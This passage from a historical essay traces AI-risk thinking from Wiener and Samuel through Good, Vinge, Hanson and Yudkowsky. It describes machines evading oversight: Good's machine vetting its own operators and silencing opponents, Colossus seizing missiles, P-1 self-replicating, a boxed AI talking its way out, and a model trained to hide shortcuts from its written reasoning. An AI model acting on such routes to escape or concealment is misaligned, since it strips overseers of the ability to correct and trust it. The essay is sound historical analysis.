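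Not every stand-in for a goal is dangerous. Businesses use sales targets and production quotas, and most survive, partly because somebody notices when the warehouse is full. An owner who had looked inside after one day would have lost $100. He could also have told the machine to maximise profit, which would have solved this problem but might have created another if the cheapest way to make bottles involved dumping waste in a river.

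### Samuel's refutation

Newspapers reported Wiener's warning under headlines such as "Machines That Think Held Evil", shown in a clipping in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. The best-informed reply, published in *Science* in September 1960, came from Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program.

According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He said that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's by specified rules. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

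Samuel's denial that machines have a will is a good answer to the genie story, but not to Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which has no will either. Every unsold bottle results from the owner's own instruction, so the example fits very well with Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from.

Samuel's other claim, that nothing comes out which has not been put in, can mean that a program's moves follow from what the programmer gave it, or that the programmer knows what those moves will be. The rules of chess in a sense contain every possible game, but someone who writes them down still does not know who will win tomorrow. Samuel was right in the first sense, but Wiener's argument required only that a programmer may not know the program's moves in advance.

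Samuel's own program is evidence for Wiener's argument about time. It beat the Connecticut state champion, who was then ranked fourth in the country, according to *Arthur Lee Samuel*. By 1964 it consistently beat Samuel too. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, completing in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to show that the machine was not really superior, but someone who needs years to follow a decision cannot check it before it takes effect.

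Samuel also insisted that a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how to proceed, and that teaching it to be intelligent required a higher order of intelligence than the machine would have. This was reasonable for his own program, since he had written the routines by which it remembered positions and improved its judgement of them, but it describes today's large neural networks poorly. Engineers choose the training data, the learning method and the score, but they do not write the rules by which the network answers a question, and they often cannot find those rules afterwards. The training data also includes a great deal of text that none of them has read.

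Wiener's points about time, information and purpose apply to learning systems at least as well as they did to checkers programs. Samuel's view of responsibility also holds up, because people still choose what the system is rewarded for, and its lack of a will does not excuse them.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still disagreed with Wiener, accusing him of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and calling his fears largely unjustified. Samuel was commenting on a much calmer paper that Wiener wrote in 1952. He attributed the calm partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be much less complex than brains, and added that Wiener could not have foreseen chips with a million circuit elements. But if Wiener had been calm because he expected computers to stay weak, their growing power was a reason to worry more.

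The great benefits that computers had brought by 1981 are better evidence for Samuel's side, since they show that ruin was not imminent. But Samuel also remarked that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised, so people had little experience of what happens when a machine runs for months without anyone checking it.

### The wider argument about thinking machines

Samuel and Wiener were taking part in a larger dispute about whether machines could be intelligent. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, surveyed it in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", which appeared in the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*. Armer treated intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions, so a machine could be ahead of people in one respect and far behind in another. If he was right, a machine could pursue a goal very well and still be very bad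 at recognizing that the goal was foolish.

Burck found that researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they had achieved. Samuel had offered his readers a choice between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion, and expected them to reject both. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came close to accepting that will is an illusion. They argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, with genes and experience in place of a program. In their view, being programmed doesn't prevent a machine from doing something original.

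The psychologist Ulric Neisser was less impressed by the machines but more worried about how people would use them. He pointed out that people act from many motives at once, while a computer works only on the problem it has been given. This may be why incomplete instructions to people often turn out well. A factory manager told to raise output also wants to keep his job and stay on good terms with the sales department, so he is likely to speak up if the warehouse is full.

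Burck also reported a warning about the misuse of computers that David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had published in *Science*. One of their examples was a program that plots the route of a new highway from physical factors without accounting for how ugly the result will be. They opposed using mechanised decisions in human affairs without proper human review until people could say "more perfectly what we want from the machines".

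Burck replied that this was supposition, and that any company that left its judgement to a machine would soon lose out to its competitors. Competition would certainly put the bottle factory out of business, but it would do nothing about the highway, because the people who have to look at it are not the planners' customers.

Robert Fano of MIT's Project MAC, a large effort to let many people share one computer, blamed irresponsible users. A magazine article published with the Wiener interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* quoted Fano comparing a computer to a knife, which people use both to eat and as a weapon. The comparison fits Wiener's earlier fear that a small group would use machines to control everyone else. It fits the bottle factory less well, because a knife does not choose how to reach a goal, and the factory's owner made a mistake without meaning any harm.

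### A kind instruction, strictly enforced

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is a harder case than the bottle factory because the instruction is kind and covers most of what the person who wrote it cared about. The story's robots, called humanoids, exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* finds that this motto makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws, but more briefly.

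In the original text (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), the humanoids arrive in a small town and offer every household a free trial. A humanoid visits Underhill, who sells clumsier robots. It asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service, but tells him he has no choice. One of his salesmen resigns because a humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid police officer stops him. It says that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, and that police won't be needed once the humanoids supervise everyone completely.

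Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed the machines to protect people and made sure that nobody could interfere with their work. When he tries to stop them, they operate on his brain. Afterwards he has forgotten his past and says he is happy. Underhill ends up sitting with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

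The owner of the bottle factory eventually learns of his mistake from his bank balance. It is hard to think of a figure that would reveal what is wrong with the humanoids, because they have altered the evidence people would need to judge them. Accidents become rarer, and people who complain soon stop because surgery has removed their wish to complain. A survey of human satisfaction would count Sledge's operation as a success.

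There is no switch either. Sledge left it out for a good reason, to prevent anyone from turning the humanoids into weapons. But this also meant that nobody could correct mistakes in his instruction.

If the motto also said that people must be free to take risks, somebody would have to decide which risks. The motto already tells the humanoids both to obey people and to guard them from harm, and these instructions conflict when a drunk man orders a humanoid to let him drive. People also disagree about how much safety to give up for freedom. Underhill is miserable without his business, while his former salesman may be content. The comparison between U and V assumes a single V, but here there may be several, so even a carefully written objective would have to favour some people over others.

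Muehlhauser labels the story an example of perverse instantiation, which means satisfying a goal in a way that the person who set it would reject. The label describes the surgery well, but it doesn't cover the free trials, failing businesses and transfers of property by which the humanoids take over. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, an appreciation written for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Stoddard treats the story as one about freedom.

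Williamson himself explained the story differently. He said in 1991 that its emotional force probably came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so frightened of the dangers around them that she kept him in a crib for too long. He felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them. Unlike a literal-minded machine, a mother may understand that her child wants to get out and still keep him in. If Williamson was writing about that, a better understanding of human wishes would not have been enough to make the humanoids harmless.

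### Gadget worship and convenient mistakes

In Wiener's 1960 paper, the owner of the bottle factory makes an honest mistake. *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) also describes people who stand to gain from an incomplete instruction.

Wiener returned to the war game to explain how this could happen. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so estimates of the damage were guesses. People who guessed low could present themselves as patriots. The armed forces and missile companies also had reasons to prefer low guesses, because a war that destroyed everyone would leave them without a purpose or a market. Wiener expected many of the people who helped program such a game to ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive".

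Wiener's gadget worshiper likes servants who never argue, but he also wants to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective. The device appeals to him partly because nobody fully understands it. Wiener compared this way of avoiding responsibility with shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide which of them to eat first, and with the practice of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges.

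Wiener used the word simony, the old name for buying and selling church offices and their powers, to describe the selfish use of automatic machines, whether for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war. He objected to the purposes themselves, and a machine that carried them out exactly as intended would make matters worse.

Wiener was also sceptical of "failsafe" devices, which are meant to fail harmlessly. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks, because they know that pumps can explode. He thought the method was of very little value against a danger nobody had recognised yet.

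He doubted that anyone could write complete rules for good translation, so he made a more practical suggestion: an expert human translator should act as a critic and teach the machine by correcting its exercises. He also described a simpler test, in which one machine translates English into Danish, an independent machine translates it back, and a reader compares the two English texts. He called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The machines must be independent because two machines that shared a private code could pass the test even if the Danish were unreadable.

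Wiener's proposal for a human critic resembles the modern practice of training language models on people's ratings, but that doesn't show that anyone got the idea from him. Technical readers have been more interested in the 1960 paper. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, noted its strong overlap with the forum's discussions of AI risk and quoted the passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice. These passages describe problems that a designer might solve, unlike a manager's wish to escape blame, which changing a program can't correct.

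*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies Wiener's phrase "gadget worshiper" to chatbots and traces his complaint to an engineer he knew, probably Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Wiener said this man never thought beyond building the gadget to how it would fit into human society.

### From paperclips to training scores

The most famous successor to the bottle factory comes from Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He imagined a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field) whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

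In both examples, a manufacturer pursues a simple goal and doesn't stop when it should, but Bostrom changed the reason it keeps going. Wiener's factory keeps running because its owner finds out too late, and bankruptcy eventually stops it. Bostrom's machine would have a reason to prevent people from interfering, since a new goal would mean fewer paperclips. The original choice of goal therefore matters much more, and Bostrom's remedy was to give a superintelligence philanthropic values from the start. He also warned of a danger closer to Williamson's story than to Wiener's factory, a false utopia that looks desirable in advance but turns out to have lost something essential to human flourishing.

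Unlike *God and Golem, Inc.*, with its generals and missile companies, Bostrom's example includes no one who stands to profit from the paperclips or uses the machine to avoid responsibility. Leaving these people out makes the technical problem easier to see, but it also makes a bad objective look like an accident.

The paperclip example depends on what the machine is trying to achieve. A common objection is that a machine clever enough to conquer the earth would know that nobody wanted the planet covered in paperclips. It probably would, but knowing what its makers meant does not make it try to achieve that. Similarly, a tax adviser may understand exactly what a law was meant to do and still look for ways around it.

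The objection is stronger when applied to how people now instruct machines. Someone who makes a vague request to a chatbot usually gets something close to what they meant, because the system has learned how people use words from a vast amount of human writing. Wiener expected machines to follow instructions as literally as the monkey's paw, but in ordinary conversation they mostly do not.

The problem remains in training, where a system changes in whatever way improves its score. Suppose developers want a model to take fewer shortcuts, but they penalize only the shortcuts it mentions in the reasoning it writes before answering. The model could then improve its score by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without writing about them.

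In either case, anyone who read only the written reasoning would think that training was solving the problem. A penalty on open discussion can favour silence even if the model has no wish to deceive.

Such a penalty would also make it harder for the developers to notice their mistake. In the bottle factory, the full warehouse showed that the objective was wrong. Here the penalty would change the evidence itself. Somewhat like Wiener's patient with ataxia, the developers could still intervene but would be less able to tell when they should. To avoid this, they would have to tolerate reading about shortcuts they dislike and find another way to discourage them.

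## Self-improving machines, from science fiction magazines to mathematics

None of Wiener's machines could design another machine. His bottle factory ran the same way for six months, so its owner had plenty of time to look inside the warehouse. A machine that could design a better machine might leave people much less time, since the better machine could start on the next design at once. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. In this framing, people lose control because machines improve faster than anyone can understand or correct them, and responsibility lies mostly with whoever builds the first machine that can start the process.

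### Writers and scientists as one readership

John W. Campbell imagined machines designing their own successors five years before he became the editor of *Astounding*. In "The Last Evolution", which *Amazing Stories* published in 1932, aliens attack a solar system where people and thinking machines live on good terms. The machines design a new kind of machine, made of force instead of metal, which inherits the solar system after humanity has died out. Muehlhauser lists the story beside *Erewhon* as a treatment of machine succession. Unlike Campbell's machines, Butler's need people to breed them.

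Campbell had studied physics, and many scientists read the magazines or wrote fiction. In 1966 the physicist Hannes Alfvén, who later won a Nobel Prize, published a book under a pen name about computers taking over society.

The computing press reviewed such stories seriously. In December 1962 the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* published *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), in which Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed more than two dozen stories. She thought revolt was no longer a major theme, partly because so many writers had adopted Asimov's laws. Most of the writers cared more about who makes decisions and who is responsible for a computer's instructions. Ascher hoped the stories would prompt people who worked with computers to discuss their social responsibilities.

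Self-improvement is not among her themes. In the story that comes closest, "The Maker of Computing Machines", an inventor builds a series of computers with goals and the ability to change them. He then realises that the next series will also need benevolence.

Good belonged to this readership and had written for *Computers and Automation* in 1959. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he found it curious that people seldom made his argument outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Few science fiction writers were making the argument either, if Ascher's selection was typical.

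Minsky later warned, in his epilogue to Vinge's science fiction book *True Names*, that the greatest risk would come when people designed goal-seeking programs that could make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to do this partly to avoid the effort of working out what they wanted.

### From von Neumann's threshold to Good's explosion

The mathematical version begins with the question of whether a machine can build something more complex than itself. A machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes. In lectures from 1948 and 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann proposed that machines below a certain level of complexity can only produce things simpler than themselves, while machines above that level could build more complex ones, in a process that could become "explosive".

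Von Neumann described what is possible without saying that the process would be fast, and a more complex machine need not be more intelligent. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and cybernetician, came closer to the later argument in 1952, when he suggested that a self-copying machine able to learn might make other machines better adapted to their surroundings.

Good used von Neumann's vocabulary in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture is about artificial neurons, and Good discusses the explosion only on the last page. He estimated that a machine that could start it would cost perhaps $100 million, and guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". He cited von Neumann only for work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, so the shared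 vocabulary suggests a connection but doesn't prove it.

The critical size mattered to Good because it affected how much warning people would get. If machines are of little use until they approach that size, people could go very quickly from no good machines to many excellent ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would make the change more gradual and give people a chance to adapt. Muehlhauser's extract from the lecture ends just before this proposal.

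Good published an essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence in 1962 and gave the argument its best-known form in a 1965 paper. When he introduced the intelligence explosion in that paper, he cited only his own work: the 1962 essay, the 1959 lecture and a 1951 book review.

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

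Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we* calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof". The argument is short, but it depends on several premises that he could not prove.

One premise of I. J. Good's argument is that people can build a machine that designs machines as well as they do. Good expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his error about the date does not show that the rest of the argument is wrong.

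Another premise is that machines would not stop at the human level. B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could match a human brain, they could probably reach ultraintelligence "at double the cost". His estimate is plausible if intelligence depends mainly on size, but he gave no evidence for it.

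Good also assumed that better designers build better machines, which is probably his safest premise. If people can build a machine more capable than themselves, a more capable designer should be able to do at least as well, and probably better. But the premise does not specify how much better each machine would be, and Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on the size of those improvements.

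Finally, the machine has to design a successor. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. A selfish machine could do this without creating a rival.

Good thought the possible benefits justified a large expense. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". At that value, even a minute chance of success would justify spending 100 million pounds. Good admitted that the value could be negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant. By the same arithmetic, a minute chance of such a disaster could be a reason not to build the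 machine, so the decision requires estimates of both chances.

Even so, Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he would now replace "survival" with "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

### Why a power switch may not be enough

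Ascher had quoted a newspaper editorial that reassured readers worried about machines taking over: "one can always pull out the plug". Good replied in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) that a machine might arrange never to be without power. In the passage, which Muehlhauser reprints, the machine could recommend its own operators, advise their employers to pay them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace the operators with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

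Wiener had pointed out that an operator needs to know when to use the switch, and in Good's scenario the machine influences who that operator is. Its early recommendations would look reasonable, and an employer could accept each one without noticing a bid for power. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

Two novels describe other ways a switch can fail. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so nobody can tamper with it. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to enforce its orders. Ryan's P-1 has no single switch because it has copied itself onto computers across the network.

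In these stories, the novelists described how a clever machine could gain power over people who do not want to obey it, which Good did not do in his 1965 paper. Because intelligence alone would not let a machine launch missiles, they had to decide what the machine was connected to, who had connected it and why those people failed to stop it.

Good's argument also leaves out the personalities and grudges that the novels give their machines. This was an improvement, because a machine could keep getting better without either. But in the novels, readers also learn why people gave the machines power. In *Colossus*, a government wants a deterrent that no enemy can disable. Good's 1965 definition covers the machine's intelligence, but not who owns it or what rivalry made its owner hurry.

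In a 1970 paper, Good also proposed an association to study the dangers. He argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its repercussions would be so large that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Little seems to have come of the idea, and the paper attracted more attention for what it revealed about his secret wartime work with Turing.

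In 1982 he suggested instead building the machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. This has the same weakness as relying on a docile machine to explain how to control it. People would have to trust the machine's answer before they had a reliable way to tell whether they should.

### Vinge's route from *Omni* to NASA

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. In January 1983 he wrote about the idea in a column for *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

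In the column, Vinge wrote that if machines would soon be more intelligent than people, nobody could write a realistic story about the distant future. A story set more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge presented the idea to scientists at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Nine of the paper's thirty numbered sources are works of fiction, including Alfvén's book. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge still listed Alfvén's book and Good's paper together as reading on what might happen if AI research succeeds.

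In the 1993 paper, Vinge cited von Neumann's use of the word "singularity" in a conversation recalled by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. But Vinge thought von Neumann was still talking about ordinary technical progress, whereas his own idea depended on creating minds superior to ours. He quoted Good's definition at length but left out the sentences about science fiction. He thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

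Vinge also gave a reason to expect the process to speed up. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. He expected superior minds to run such simulations much faster still, and to use some of that speed to create their own successors.

Vinge did not think anyone could stop this by agreement, because the advantages of automation are so great that a country that bans it only lets someone else get it first. He also doubted that confining the machine would work. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have years of its own time to come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Rules built into the machine might work, but Vinge expected strict ones to make it less capable, so competitors would prefer a more dangerous model.

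He considered other routes to superior intelligence, such as closer links between people and computers. He had hoped these would be safer but became less sure, partly because people carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, which a machine built from scratch might lack.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the idea that nobody can see past the singularity. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of responses to Vinge, he complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many capable people from thinking about what might happen afterwards. The criticism is fair, because researchers may still be able to predict something useful about how superhuman minds would behave, even if novelists cannot imagine them as convincing characters.

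### When growth runs away

Whether self-improvement would lead to runaway growth in capability depends on how long each new machine takes to build and how much better it is than the last. Suppose people take two years to build the first machine, which takes one year to build the second, which takes six months to build the third. The times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to four years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that time. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, capability would pass any given level before the four years were over.

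If capability starts at 1 and the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the gains add up to 2, so capability never exceeds 3.

| Generation | Years it takes | Years so far | Capability if it doubles each time | Capability if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 16 | 2.875 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 3.996 | 1,024 | 2.998 |

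The new machines arrive on the same dates in both cases, so speed alone does not produce an explosion. The last column also fits Good's premise that better designers build better machines. In that column, a designer with capability *x* builds a machine with capability *x*/2 + 1.5. People start at 1 and build a machine at 2, which builds one at 2.5. Each machine surpasses its designer, but by half as much as the one before, so progress nearly stops.

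The time each generation takes depends on whether designers improve faster than their task gets harder. In an example where the first generation takes two years and each machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, the time halves with each generation if each doubling of capability is no harder than the last. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes two years, and capability doubles every two years indefinitely. If each is three times as hard, the generations take 2, 3 and then 4.5 years.

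Von Neumann did not need to assume anything about these rates, because he claimed only that a machine above his threshold could build a more complex one. Good needed the gains to continue until machines were far beyond people, and in 1959 he used the critical size to explain why this would happen suddenly. Vinge needed both large gains and less and less time between them, since he expected a century to bring changes that might otherwise take a million years. Campbell needed only one big improvement, which he could invent because he was writing fiction.

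### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Hanson's main objection in the same collection was that designers usually make the easiest improvements first. He considered an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. If the task never got harder, and the engineer worked 1% faster after each improvement, its intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. If the first improvement took a week, this would take 101 weeks.

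Hanson doubted that the task would stay equally hard. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades, yet chips had kept improving at about the same rate because they were also getting harder to design.

Hanson's strongest example is computer chips, because engineers used computers to design better computers. But the feedback was only partial, since people, whose brains had not improved, still did much of the thinking. An AI system that did all the thinking might behave differently. Still, Hanson's examples make it unreasonable to assume that each improvement will be as easy as the last, and anyone who predicts a runaway needs evidence on that point.

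Another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because of bottlenecks. However fast a machine thinks, it has to wait for the results of experiments, and it needs money and people's cooperation. Businesses had used computers for decades before the productivity gains became apparent, because they had to reorganise their work first.

This objection can be strong. For example, if half the time needed to develop a new machine goes into thinking and half into waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinkers would only double the pace. To go faster, they would have to run fewer experiments or get results sooner, which a clever machine might manage.

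Vinge had described a similar way for his forecast to fail. He wrote that if people never learned to automate the design of increasingly complicated hardware, improvement would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have some very powerful computers but no intellectual runaway.

Bottlenecks rule out infinitely many generations, because every real machine takes some time to build and test. But they may not leave people much safer. Suppose that no generation in the doubling example can take less than a month. The machines would reach that limit after five generations, shortly before the end of the fourth year. From then on, capability would double every month and increase about four-thousandfold in a year. Most people would find that as hard to control as a mathematical explosion, so the danger depends mainly on how soon the bottleneck starts to slow progress.

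Hanson and Vinge had to argue by analogy with schools, factories and evolution, and none of these shows whether progress would speed up or level off once machines designed machines. But waiting for direct evidence could leave little time to prepare, which supports Good's wish to discuss safeguards early. In the example where each generation takes half as long as the last, someone who waited for three generations before concluding that progress was speeding up would have used three and a half of the four years.

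## Internet mailing lists and the first institute, 1991 to 2004

Good had hoped that people would thoroughly discuss safeguards for ultraintelligent machines by 1980. Much of that discussion took place in the 1990s, on an internet mailing list whose members mostly looked forward to such machines. By 2001 one member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had started an institute to build an ultraintelligent machine and was writing at length about how to keep it from destroying humanity.

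In this framing, the danger is a superintelligence whose goals differ from the ones its programmers meant to give it. The programmers are responsible, and the remedy is to get the goals right before the machine becomes too powerful to correct.

### The Extropian list

The list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine started in 1988 by Max More, a British philosophy student at the University of Southern California, and Tom Bell, a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They named it after their word for the opposite of entropy. More's principles for the movement, reprinted in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order was More's term for the idea that free dealings between people organise a society better than a government can.

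The email list opened in 1991 and attracted thousands of subscribers over the next decade, most of whom never met. According to the website Critical Posthumanism, the subscribers included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the programmer Hal Finney. More's recommended reading on economics and society included works by Friedrich Hayek, Karl Popper and the anarcho-capitalist David Friedman, as well as Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, which celebrates systems that nobody directs. This reading list omitted Winner, who had feared such systems, as well as Ellul and Mumford.

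In polls of the list in early 2002, more than 80% of respondents were men, more than half were under thirty, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. On average, they expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017.

Members took forecasts literally and expected critics to do the same. Hughes had compared belief in Vinge's singularity to belief in the Second Coming. In a reply on 6 January, *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, Yudkowsky (2002) described the culture as one of "scientifically literate aggressive rationalists". He said the singularity's supporters had given technical arguments, and that Hughes needed to refute those before looking for religious motives.

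This is a reasonable demand, but it favours objections about whether something is possible over objections about whether it is desirable. Hans Moravec was the main speaker at the Extropians' first conference, in 1994. When the critic Mark Dery challenged him about the social and economic consequences of machine succession, Moravec called them largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Hughes also reports that members often attacked dissenters harshly, and that some women left because of the adolescent style of argument.

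### Gaps in the archive

It is hard to trace who first had which idea on the list. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that members had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private, and that publishing them would require everyone's permission. Wei Dai, who put a copy of the archive online, replied that it also contained posts from 1996 and 1997 and asked why Muehlhauser thought they were private. Anyone can now read posts from those two years, but the first five years are much harder to study, so a lack of public warnings from that time is not good evidence that nobody gave any.

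Authors also revised their web pages without keeping the old versions. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* looked for Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", and the earliest version they found had been updated in 2000. Dated emails are therefore better evidence of what he thought in 1996 than the surviving essay.

### The World Transhumanist Association and SL4

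Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Some transhumanists did not like the Extropians' politics. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 by most accounts, although Hughes gives 1997. They wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously and thought the Extropians seemed like a cult.

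Bostrom and several dozen collaborators drafted a Transhumanist Declaration, first published in 1999. They wrote that it would be tragic if needless bans prevented the benefits of technology, or if "intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. They called for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions, and for concern for the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones. By 2002 the association had about 1,500 basic members.

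Yudkowsky ran a smaller list called SL4, for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how startling ideas about the future are. Its members could take superintelligence for granted and argue about what its goals should be. Hughes had suggested that the singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. In his reply, Yudkowsky objected that he was working toward it at the Singularity Institute, and he insisted that the people working for the singularity were a separate group from the Extropians.

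### From the fastest route to Friendly AI

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in a mailing list post titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He said it included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

By 1999 Yudkowsky had a reason for the hurry, which he gave in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a document he revised over the next two years. He wrote that nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, because countries would use it in war. He argued that a superintelligence could prevent this, so people had to build one first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Volunteers would develop the basic software in the open, and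 companies would improve it because it made programming cheaper. If governments interfered, the project could move to Australia or China.

Yudkowsky was already worried about extinction, but he saw AI as the way to prevent it. The plan also called for a nonprofit, and in July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute. He then dropped the open-source industry from the plan, mainly because he now thought a small private team might be able to build a seed AI.

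In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length account of how to make a self-improving machine safe. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, however intelligent they become. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the machine is weak or misinformed, because a self-improving machine would not stay that way for long.

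His design gives the machine one ultimate goal, Friendliness, and derives every other goal from it. In his example of an AI that controls a city's traffic, a Friendly controller reduces congestion because people want to get where they are going. A controller whose ultimate goal is free-flowing traffic might run over pedestrians to keep cars moving, because nothing in its goals makes this bad. Wiener's bottle factory had the same fault, since nobody had specified what the bottles were for.

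Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to be able to correct its programmers. He imagined a country whose two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. A machine given only its programmers' party's rule would keep that rule even when the facts were against it, but one given the shared aim could find out which side is safer. The machine would treat what its programmers told it about Friendliness as evidence of what they meant, and would look for errors in the way they had built it.

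The weakness is that the machine needs some standard for recognising an error. If the programmers get that standard wrong too, the machine may "correct" itself in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was, but it could do so only if they had built in something that was not mistaken.

He later disowned most of this work, and Burden and colleagues note that he considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. In a series of 2008 posts, he explained that in the 1990s he had expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover what is right and then do it. If that were true, there would be little reason to slow down. He first worked on Friendly AI as a fallback in case it was false, and only gradually realized that Friendly AI was the whole problem. He also came to think that he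 had been far too vague and that his earlier plans might have been fatal if they had worked.

### The rule against human motives

Much of *Creating Friendly AI* argues against imagining machines as people. Yudkowsky called this habit "the curse of futurists" and tried to show, one motive at a time, that features people expect in any mind are products of human evolution.

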